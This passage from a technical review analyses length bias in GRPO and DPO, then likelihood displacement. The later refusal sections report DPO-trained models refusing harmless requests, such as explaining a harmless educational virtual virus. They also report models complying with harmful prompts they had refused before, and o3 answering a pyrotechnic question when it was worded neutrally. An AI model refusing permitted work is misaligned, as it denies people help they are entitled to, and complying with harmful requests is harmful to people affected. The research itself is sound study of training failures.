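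Mu and colleagues provide an indirect check. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B only on its wrong answers, the setting in which the division should lengthen responses most. Limiting responses to 8,192 tokens at test time lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points when the length bias was removed. On AMC 2023, the drops were 4.8 points with the bias and 4.2 without it. If the division had made responses far longer, removing it should have reduced these drops much more. However, Mu and colleagues did not report response lengths, and their training runs also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which may have prevented the bias from having its full effect.

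These results suggest that dividing by length is one of several causes of the growth in response length, and that its effect is clearest on wrong answers late in training and on models whose responses vary widely in length. They do not establish what percentage of the growth it causes. Dividing by length probably does not start the growth, and it does not explain why R1-Zero's correct answers grew as much as its wrong ones.

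The choice of divisor also affects accuracy, but neither choice is consistently better. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the GRPO and DAPO versions on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, with other settings the same. DAPO's version generally did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while GRPO's was more stable on Qwen3-1.7B. They attribute this to a side effect of DAPO's formula. Suppose the correct response in the group of four has 200 tokens and the three wrong ones have 1,800 in total. With GRPO, the correct response has the same total weight as the three wrong ones combined. With DAPO, the wrong responses have three times the total weight of the correct one, because they have nine times as many tokens and each token has a third of the advantage.

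Most of this imbalance is the weight that long wrong answers should have under the policy gradient, though Huang and colleagues regard it as a bias. Their compromise averages over the tokens of correct and wrong responses separately, then weights the two averages by the number of responses of each kind. Accuracy often held up better late in training with this method, but it also reintroduces a division by the average length of the wrong answers, so the penalty on each token weakens again if they all grow longer together.

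Longer responses can still be useful. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's formula and no length penalty, and its average response passed 12,000 tokens, with an accuracy of 19.5 percent on AIME 2024. With a length penalty, the best version reached 24.7 percent using about 6,600 tokens. But in many of their experiments, as responses grew longer, a model's most common answer to a question was more likely to be right, even when the accuracy of single responses had stopped improving. Individual responses also strayed from the right answer more often.

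## Verbosity from summed log-probabilities in preference training

In GRPO, dividing by response length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. DPO doesn't divide by length, and several research groups have blamed this for chat models' tendency to get wordier when developers train them on preferences.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the problem on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They trained it with DPO on two sets of human preferences, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. Training had amplified a small difference, since the preferred answers in the data were only about 5 percent longer than the rejected ones for the conversations (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and 8 percent longer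 for the summaries (37.9 against 35.2).

### How the sum grows with length

Written out token by token, DPO's implicit reward is

$$\beta\,h(y)=\beta\,\big(\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_{|y|}\big)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$, meaning the log of its probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference model. Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1. A 100-token response then has an implicit reward of 0.1 and a 500-token response has 0.5, although training has raised the average log-probability per token by the same amount in both. If the longer response is preferred, the 0.4 gap lowers the loss for the pair from 0.693 to 0.513. If the shorter one is preferred, the loss rises to 0.913.

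The sum makes a long response's reward larger in magnitude, but not always higher. With an average log-ratio of −0.01, the 500-token response has a reward of −0.5 and ranks below the shorter one. Negative log-ratios can easily occur because DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the sum overestimates the reward gap when the preferred response is longer, so that such pairs contribute more to training, and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter. The gradient supports only part of this:

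$$-\nabla_\theta L=\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad \Delta=\beta h(y_w)-\beta h(y_l)$$

A longer response adds more tokens to the bracket, but the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ falls as the gap $\Delta$ grows. In the example above, the weight is 0.40 when the longer response is preferred and 0.60 when the shorter one is, so an overestimated reward reduces a pair's influence.

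Suppose a toy model learns only when to stop. After each token it stops with probability $s$, and training can adjust only the logit of $s$. Raising that logit slightly changes the log-probability of a response in proportion to $1-s|y|$, because one token ends the response and all the others continue it. Subtracting the rejected response's value from the preferred one's leaves $-s(|y_w|-|y_l|)$. DPO's first step therefore makes stopping less likely in proportion to how much longer the preferred responses are on average. If preferred and rejected responses have the same average length, the step leaves $s$ unchanged. In this model, summing log-probabilities passes on any length preference in the data but doesn't create one.

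### The LD-DPO derivation

Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Dr. GRPO, set out to prove that DPO's loss is sensitive to length. They treat the loss as a function of two numbers, the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, and differentiate it with respect to each:

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

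Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the loss usually has a larger derivative with respect to the longer response's probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that training mainly makes the preferred response more likely when it is the longer one, and mainly suppresses the rejected response when that one is longer. Suppressing the rejected response need not make the short preferred response more likely. They attribute verbosity to this asymmetry.

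The formula is correct, but training adjusts the parameters, not the two probabilities directly. The chain rule multiplies each derivative by $\nabla_\theta\pi=\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, and the probability cancels. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9, the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The derivative for the preferred response is then nearly 38,000 times larger than for the rejected one, but a given change in its log-probability also moves its probability 38,000 times less. These factors cancel, so both log-probabilities have equal weight, as in the gradient above.

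Another weakness is that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities can be very large even when they are the same length, because it also reflects how predictable the wording is. If both responses have 100 tokens and their log-probabilities average −0.5 and −0.6 per token, the first is about 22,000 times as probable as the second.

The remedy, LD-DPO, does single out length. It discounts the tokens beyond the length $m$ of the shorter response:

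$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\le m}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\alpha\sum_{t>m}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

With $\alpha=1$, LD-DPO is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha=0$, the extra tokens contribute nothing to the loss. When the two responses are equally long, the second sum is empty, so LD-DPO is identical to DPO.

Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, starting from both a lightly trained and a publicly released chat version of each. They trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 60,000 preference pairs. DPO lengthened answers in 11 of 12 comparisons across two chat benchmarks. In their summary, they report that LD-DPO's answers were 10 to 40 percent shorter than DPO's. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the reduction ranged from 8 percent (487 to 449 tokens, on Llama2-13B-Chat) to 39 percent (235 to 144, on the lightly trained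 Llama3-8B). Length-adjusted win rates rose in all six settings. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.3 for the Llama2 chat model and 0.6 for the Qwen2 chat model, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models are less sensitive to length.

One ablation doesn't fit the theory well. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens. Discounting only the preferred responses reduced the average to 352, and discounting only the rejected ones reduced it to 351. The second reduction is unexpected because the extra tokens of a long rejected response should teach a model to avoid length, so discounting them should have made answers longer.

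The reference model may explain this, because the published LD-DPO formula discounts only the policy's log-probabilities. If the reference model's log-probabilities are not discounted, a long response starts training with an inflated reward. DPO then gives its pair more weight if the response is the rejected one and less if it is the preferred one. Both changes would favor short answers, and LD-DPO would then work largely by reweighting pairs.

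### Dividing by length

A simpler remedy is to average instead of summing. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model altogether and used the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. Meng and colleagues used the average because it is close to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text, and because a plain sum would force the model to inflate the probabilities of long preferred responses to score them above shorter rejected ones.

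Removing SimPO's division by response length made a Mistral 7B model produce long, repetitive text and lowered its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5 to 11.9 percent. This is strong evidence about SimPO, but it does not carry over to DPO, because summing log-probabilities does far more damage without a reference model. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and every token has a probability of 0.9. Without the division, a pair with a 500-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected response starts with a gradient weight of 0.985. If the lengths are swapped, the weight is 0.015. Pairs that favor the longer answer would therefore dominate training even if the dataset held equally many of each kind. In DPO, both pairs start with a weight of 0.5 because every log-ratio starts at zero.

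Meng and colleagues' measurements fit this difference. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. They also note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so the correlation is a poor guide to how much a model writes.

A fairer comparison keeps the reference model and replaces only the sum with an average. Lu and colleagues included such a version of DPO as a baseline. They averaged the log-ratios over each response, then multiplied both averages by the mean length of the two responses to keep the overall scale. They trained Tulu2-13B, an open chat model, on UltraFeedback with both versions. Its answers averaged 262 tokens before this training, 372 after standard DPO and 283 after the averaged version, so averaging removed about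 four fifths of the growth in length.

That is the best evidence from 2024 that the form of the loss matters, although other results limit how far it generalizes. SamPO, the method Lu and colleagues recommend, equalizes token counts by randomly sampling tokens from the longer response. This should remove the same dependence on length, but its answers still averaged 339 tokens. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ordinary DPO left response length almost unchanged (421 tokens before, 422 after). *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that keeps the summed log-probabilities and still gave some of the shortest answers among the methods tested.

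DPO treats the whole response as a single choice, and the log-probability of a whole response is a sum by definition, so the sum is also not a mistake in the way that GRPO's division is. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows formally that DPO implicitly assigns every response a length of one. Dividing by the real length breaks DPO's exact link to the KL-penalized objective, so the division needs its own justification.

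Sadhika Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, offers a justification for dividing by length when another model has labeled the data. She assumes that the labeling model's reward grows in proportion to length, so that $r_{\text{LM}}(x,y)=|y|\,r^\star(x,y)$, where $r^\star$ is the quality the developer cares about. Training should then recover $r^\star$. Setting $r^\star$ equal to $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$ and placing it in the usual sigmoid gives SimPO's loss without the margin. Malladi acknowledges that she worked backward from the answer and offers intuition more than proof. She also sees no reason to think that $r^\star$ follows the Bradley-Terry model. By her argument, dividing by length corrects for a bias in the labels, so it would not be needed if the labels were unbiased.

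### How a slight preference in the data can double the length

The rival explanation is that preference data favors long answers and DPO learns that preference. A short calculation suggests that this is compatible with the small gaps Park and colleagues found in their data, because even a slight preference for length can make a policy's answers much longer. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model's answers average 80 tokens, with the same chance of stopping after every token, and people's reward rises by 0.000625 per token. People would then prefer an answer 80 tokens longer 51.2 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy's answers would average about 160 tokens.

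At a preference of 52.5 percent, the average length becomes infinite. More generally, Malladi notes that the normalizing constant in DPO's derivation may not exist unless something bounds the length or makes the reward decay with it. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not exact predictions, because real training stops well short of the optimum and people do not want endless answers. The mechanism depends on both the data and the form of the objective, since the preference comes from the labels and the factor $1/\beta$ magnifies it. With $\beta=0.5$, the same preference lengthens answers only to about 89 tokens. Park and colleagues likewise found that a smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers.

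They also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference dataset, but that length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on answers the trained model had written. They concluded that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits the weaknesses of a separate reward model.

The sum could produce this contrast without any learned preference for length. Averaged over the policy's own samples, $h$ is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative and accumulates token by token. Longer samples therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards whatever the model has learned. This need not hold for answers from a dataset. The weak correlation on those answers does not rule out the data as a cause, however. In the calculation above, a difference of 74 tokens, about one standard deviation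 in the conversation data, changes the reward by only 0.046. An effect that small would have almost no visible influence on a correlation, but it is enough to double the length. The result is consistent with a cause in the formula, the data or both.

The correlation can do harm when developers use the implicit reward to label data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to rank a DPO-trained model's own answers, creating data for another round of training. The preferred answers averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones, even though length differences in UltraFeedback, the original training data, were almost balanced. A small penalty per character changed the average gap to −21 characters. Without such a correction, the correlation produced by the sum becomes a length bias in the next dataset.

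### Separating the formula from the data

Training on length-matched pairs would test whether DPO lengthens a model's output even without a length gap in the data. For each prompt, researchers could sample many responses and keep pairs with the same number of tokens but a clear difference in quality. If DPO still lengthened the output, a length gap in the training pairs could not be the cause. The content of the preferred responses could still favor length, for instance if raters like worked examples, which make responses longer when the model's output isn't held to a fixed length.

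Testing the effect of dividing by length requires pairs of unequal length whose differences balance out, so that for every preferred response 100 tokens longer than its rival, another is 100 tokens shorter. Pairs matched for length cannot be used, because the rescaled average of Lu and colleagues then gives exactly the same loss as DPO. With balanced pairs, any difference in output between summing and averaging would come from the formula alone. Repeating the comparison on data that favors long answers would measure how much summing amplifies an existing bias.

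Lu and colleagues ran an experiment close to part of this design. They split UltraFeedback into 27,000 pairs with a longer preferred response and 27,000 with a shorter one. After DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 for the first set and 40.6 for the second. Using SamPO on the second set raised its average to 49.7. The formula clearly matters when the preferred responses are shorter, but these scores measure accuracy and instruction following, not the length of the answers.

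*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) trims the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, on the grounds that differences in quality appear early. But the shorter response keeps its ending, so training can still raise or lower the probability of stopping there, depending on whether that response was preferred.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs that are matched in length for one skill, choosing the right software tool. In these pairs, the rejected response is a copy of the preferred one with a different tool name, and both have about seven or eight words. On the 447 pairs about style, the model could have reduced the loss through length alone, so the study divides log-probabilities by response length for all pairs. This keeps length from distorting the study's measurement of lost capabilities,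 but it also means the study can't show how summed log-probabilities would have compared.

### Results on newer models

Dividing summed log-probabilities by length has since become a common option. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it to train models such as Apertus-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and *Limite 1B* (2026) adopted it because a summed margin partly reflects length instead of quality. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the average for its OLMo experiments and the sum for its standard DPO setting.

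All three set $\beta$ to 5 with the average, which complicates comparison with summed DPO at 0.1. Both versions give each token the same weight in a 50-token response, but in a 500-token response the average gives each token a tenth of the weight the sum does. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) points out that normalizing effectively lowers $\beta$. In its tests on Llama-3-8B, adding length normalization to a weighted form of DPO significantly hurt results on two of the chat benchmarks. *FuseChat-3.0* (2025) found that averaging modestly raised the overall score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 46.2 with the sum to 47.3, mostly through gains in mathematics and coding. Neither result measures verbosity directly.

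DPO has also lengthened answers on a recent model. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), it raised Qwen3-8B's average response on a Russian chat benchmark from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The paper attributes the increase to the reward model, which favored verbose answers. GRPO also exploited that preference when it ran without a length penalty or a stronger KL penalty. GRPO does not use DPO's summed reward, so this suggests that the preference labels caused at least part of the increase.

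However, some current labelers don't favor length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models picked the correct solution to school mathematics problems over an incorrect one. An older model based on DeBERTa chose correctly 83.7 percent of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5 percent when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise, and the largest gap was 81.2 percent for concise solutions against 56.2 percent for verbose ones. Malladi's assumption would fail for labels from models like these four, and dividing by length could correct for a bias that doesn't exist.

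In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual preference data by favoring short answers. They sampled 16 answers per mathematics problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, kept the problems it always solved, and marked the shortest answer to each as preferred and the longest as rejected. DPO then cut the average response on MATH-500 from 4,223 to 2,823 tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged, while SimPO cut it only to 3,750. DPO's larger effect is consistent with a summed loss that passes on whatever length difference the pairs contain, in either direction, rather than one that favors long answers regardless of the data. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summing, since SimPO also lacks a reference model and Hong and colleagues found both methods highly dependent on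 their settings.

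## Refusals that disappear during refusal training

DPO's loss can fall even when both responses in a pair become less likely. Razin and colleagues call the drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". When the preferred responses are refusals of harmful requests, displacement can make a model refuse less often after training meant to make it refuse more. Here, a refusal means declining a request because it seems harmful, not because the model is unsure of the answer.

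### How both responses can lose probability

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with one particular refusal 60 percent of the time and with another refusal 30 percent of the time. The remaining 10 percent covers everything else it might write. A preference pair marks the first refusal as preferred and the second as rejected. With $\beta=0.1$, two very different outcomes of training have the same loss:

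| | Before training | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Rejected response | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| All other responses | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Preferred ÷ rejected | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

The loss depends only on how the ratio in the fourth row compares with its value in the reference model. In the first outcome, the other responses gain 0.45, and the loss is the same whether they are politer refusals or instructions for building a weapon.

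DPO's gradient pushes the preferred response up, so the first outcome needs an explanation. The preferred response could not become less likely if each response had its own independent score, like tokens A and B in the earlier toy model. A small DPO step would raise the preferred score and lower the rejected one by the same amount. The preferred response's log-probability would then change in proportion to one minus its own probability, plus the rejected response's probability. That total is 0.70 here and can never be negative. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for a network trained on one pair of single-token responses, provided that training doesn't change the network's internal representation of the prompt. Displacement becomes possible once training can change that representation, because the scores of all tokens depend on it.

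### Training for "No" and getting "Yes"

To find the simplest setting in which displacement occurs, Razin and colleagues used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it, with answers of a single token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained three small open models with DPO, using one prompt per run and 100 steps. The preferred token lost at least 0.21 of probability at some point in training. When the two tokens had similar meanings, the probability often went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning:

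| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall of the preferred token | Tokens with another meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Displacement was harmless in other cases. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to conflicts between training examples or to responses with many tokens. Neither can be the cause here, because the experiment used one prompt and each answer was a single token.

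The step-by-step results show that the shift to opposite meanings was brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 0.40 on average within the first five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" with a leading space, which are separate tokens. In Gemma-2B, "No" itself had gained 0.82 on average by step 5. The falls in the table are the largest between any two steps of a run, so they can be much larger than the net change. The early phase still matters in practice because developers often go through their preference data only once, rather than training on a single pair for 100 steps.

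### Where the probability goes

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token unembedding. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's unembedding, which is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions.

For a pair of single-token responses, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, where $W$ denotes a token's unembedding. The score of any token $z$ then changes in proportion to

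$$\big\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

A two-dimensional example shows how this can favor "Yes". The first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, −1). A step of size 1 along it changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1. If their probabilities started at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, they become 0.43, 0.03 and 0.54. "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the model away from "No" and toward agreement.

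The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which push "No" up, so the two effects compete in a real network. Razin and colleagues split the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$ into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along the vector had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part had length 3.14. The perpendicular part was longer in all six combinations of model and token pair, which helps explain why unrelated or opposite tokens can gain probability.

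Whole responses affect each other in a similar way. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one DPO step on a single pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, while the probability of an unrelated response barely changed. The paper suggests this "semantic spillover" as a possible cause of displacement. If increases in probability spread to similar responses, decreases probably do too, so lowering the probability of a rejected refusal may also lower that of the preferred refusal, which is very similar.

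### A score for pairs that are too similar

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\big\langle E(y_w),\,E(y_l)\big\rangle-\big\|E(y_w)\big\|^2$$

$E(y)$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of response $y$. The first term measures how closely the two responses' sums align, and the second subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. If $E(y_w)$ is (3, 1), a rejected response whose sum is (4, 1) scores 3, and one whose sum is (−1, 3) scores −10. The theory predicts more displacement for the pair with the higher score.

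The score simplifies a formula for how fast the preferred response's log-probability changes. In that formula, each inner product between two token positions has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because, on average, more than 69 percent of them were positive.

The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell further for subsets with higher scores and rose for the lowest-scoring subset. Neither the edit distance between the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted these changes.

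The CHES score also depends on response length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99 percent of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. Removing high-scoring pairs would therefore tend to leave pairs with longer preferred responses, which could make a DPO-trained model wordier. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version of the score in their refusal experiment.

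### The refusal experiment

The experiment used two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to each of 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both were of the same kind. Both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts, so most pairs resembled "No" and "Never".

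One pass of DPO over the training prompts lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on those prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. After training, the models complied with some requests for which they had originally written two refusals. The training data included nothing meant to preserve helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

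The reward model's tie-breaking was not the main cause of the drop in refusals. If it had scored the softer of two refusals higher, the data would have trained the models to refuse less firmly, but Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random.

They then tried three remedies. One added a supervised term to the DPO loss, which rewards the model directly for making the preferred response more likely. Another replaced the data with responses from a range of models, pairing a refusal with a non-refusal according to human labels. The last kept the original loss but trained only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The average change in the log-probability of preferred responses differed widely:

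| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the preferred responses still became much less likely. A model can become less likely to produce a particular refusal while becoming more likely to refuse in different words, so the log-probability of the preferred response is a poor measure of safety.

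The comparison has two weaknesses. Five percent of the training prompts is about 18 pairs, so one pass over the filtered data involves far fewer updates than one pass over the full set. Having fewer updates could explain why filtered training did less damage, but not why refusals increased. The runs on human-labeled pairs also used a learning rate one-fifth as high as the others, so their results may not be due entirely to the better data.

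### Whether the loss or the data is at fault

Razin and colleagues emphasize the data and recommend choosing pairs whose responses are clearly different. The loss matters too, because adding the supervised term prevented the drop on the same pairs. Changing either the data or the loss was enough, so the problem comes from their combination. DPO doesn't determine what happens to the probabilities of all other responses, and pairs of near-identical refusals give the network little information about which of those responses to avoid.

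The same loss can also make a model refuse too much. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned eight open base models to follow instructions, then trained them with DPO on pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful SORRY-Bench prompts fell from 37–42 percent to 3–6 percent. But on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from about 2 percent to 11–45 percent. One DPO-trained model refused to explain how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes.

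The preferred responses lost probability in this experiment too, as Cherednichenko and Klypa show for Gemma-2, but here the probability seems to have gone to refusals. The reason may be geometric. Just as moving from "Never" toward "No" can overshoot to "Yes", moving from an unsafe answer toward a safe and helpful one may overshoot to a flat refusal. Displacement can therefore make a model either less safe or overcautious, and a developer cannot predict which from the formula alone.

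Some loss of probability is expected in any case, because the log-ratio $h$ for responses sampled from the reference model averages $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Razin and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the model itself, so apart from sampling error, the preferred responses could gain log-probability on average only if the rejected ones lost at least as much. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Rafailov and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the log-probability of preferred responses should fall under DPO.

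*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) goes further and argues that the fall can be part of learning. Preferred responses often lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution. If people judge answers by many different criteria, matching their preferences may require spreading probability more evenly, which lowers those peaks. This plausibly explains why DPO often improves general instruction following despite displacement. In refusal training, however, displacement can still be harmful because some of the responses that gain probability comply with harmful requests.

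### Displacement in GRPO

GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and several papers have found a milder form of the problem there. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) calls it "lazy likelihood displacement", in which correct answers lose probability or gain very little. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compared ordinary GRPO with a version that ignores wrong responses, and the results indicated that wrong responses can hinder the learning of correct ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that, in agents that use search tools, the effect is worse when the wrong responses resemble the correct ones or when the model already gave the wrong ones low probability.

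Lowering the probability of one response can affect others through shared representations, so displacement can also occur when the loss depends on more than a gap. But GRPO keeps sampling new responses from the current policy, so if a bad response becomes more likely, it will probably appear in a later group, receive a low reward and lose probability again. DPO on a fixed dataset never scores a response outside its pairs. Displacement toward bad responses should therefore be less persistent in GRPO, but only if the reward function assigns them low scores.

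### Changing the loss

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of displacement to the KL penalty. DPO's derivation applies this penalty to every possible response, but the paper proves that applying it only to the responses in the dataset gives the same loss. In that case, multiplying a response's probability by $t$ gives a penalty proportional to $t\ln t$, which is lowest when the probability falls to about 37% of its original value ($t=1/e$), rather than when it stays the same ($t=1$).

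If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best policy for the second problem multiplies the probability of every response in the dataset by 0.37 or less. The probability of the preferred response in the opening example would fall from 0.60 to 0.22 or lower. This suggests that displacement is a skewed optimum, but the result describes only the best solutions, not the path that training takes. The same loss also fits the original problem, in which the penalty covers all responses.

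Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, replaces $t\ln t$ with $(\ln t)^2/2$, which is lowest when the probability has not changed. They used each loss to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data, 99.63 percent kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21 percent under SquaredPO. A GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8 percent of the time after one pass but only 34.7 percent after four, while SquaredPO's win rate stayed at about 51 percent.

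The new loss, SquaredPO, mostly protects against the effects of training for too long, since DPO did about as well after a single pass. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but they did not prove that it is sufficient. They also did not test refusals.

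Cherednichenko and Klypa did test refusals. Their loss, also called Suan, adds a penalty that grows as either response's probability moves away from its value in the reference model, so widening the gap by lowering both probabilities increases the penalty. At their recommended settings, the penalty pulls on each response with a strength of at most 0.05. The push to widen the gap falls below 0.05 once the preferred response is about seven times as likely as the rejected one. Suan-trained models refused 3 to 5 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, far fewer than DPO-trained models did, but gave unsafe answers to 8 to 16 percent of the harmful SORRY-Bench prompts. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, which may have favored Suan.

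Many other fixes weaken the push that lowers the rejected response's probability, or they protect the preferred response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the push when the rejected response is already very unlikely. It also describes earlier methods, including DPO-Positive, which keeps the preferred response from losing probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which found displacement in both training and test data, adds a coefficient that controls the balance between the two responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats the gap between the responses as only a proxy for alignment and looks for parameter changes that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

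It is unclear whether such changes make models better overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* uses a supervised term that largely kept the probability of preferred responses from falling. But it cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for multiple comparisons. Preventing displacement may matter mainly when the responses that gain probability are harmful, and a general benchmark could easily miss that.

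### Safe-completion training

Refusals can also become rarer because developers stop rewarding them. OpenAI trained earlier reasoning models such as o3 to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic device. o3 answered in full when the question was worded neutrally, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

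Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the response instead of the user's intent. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a response is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

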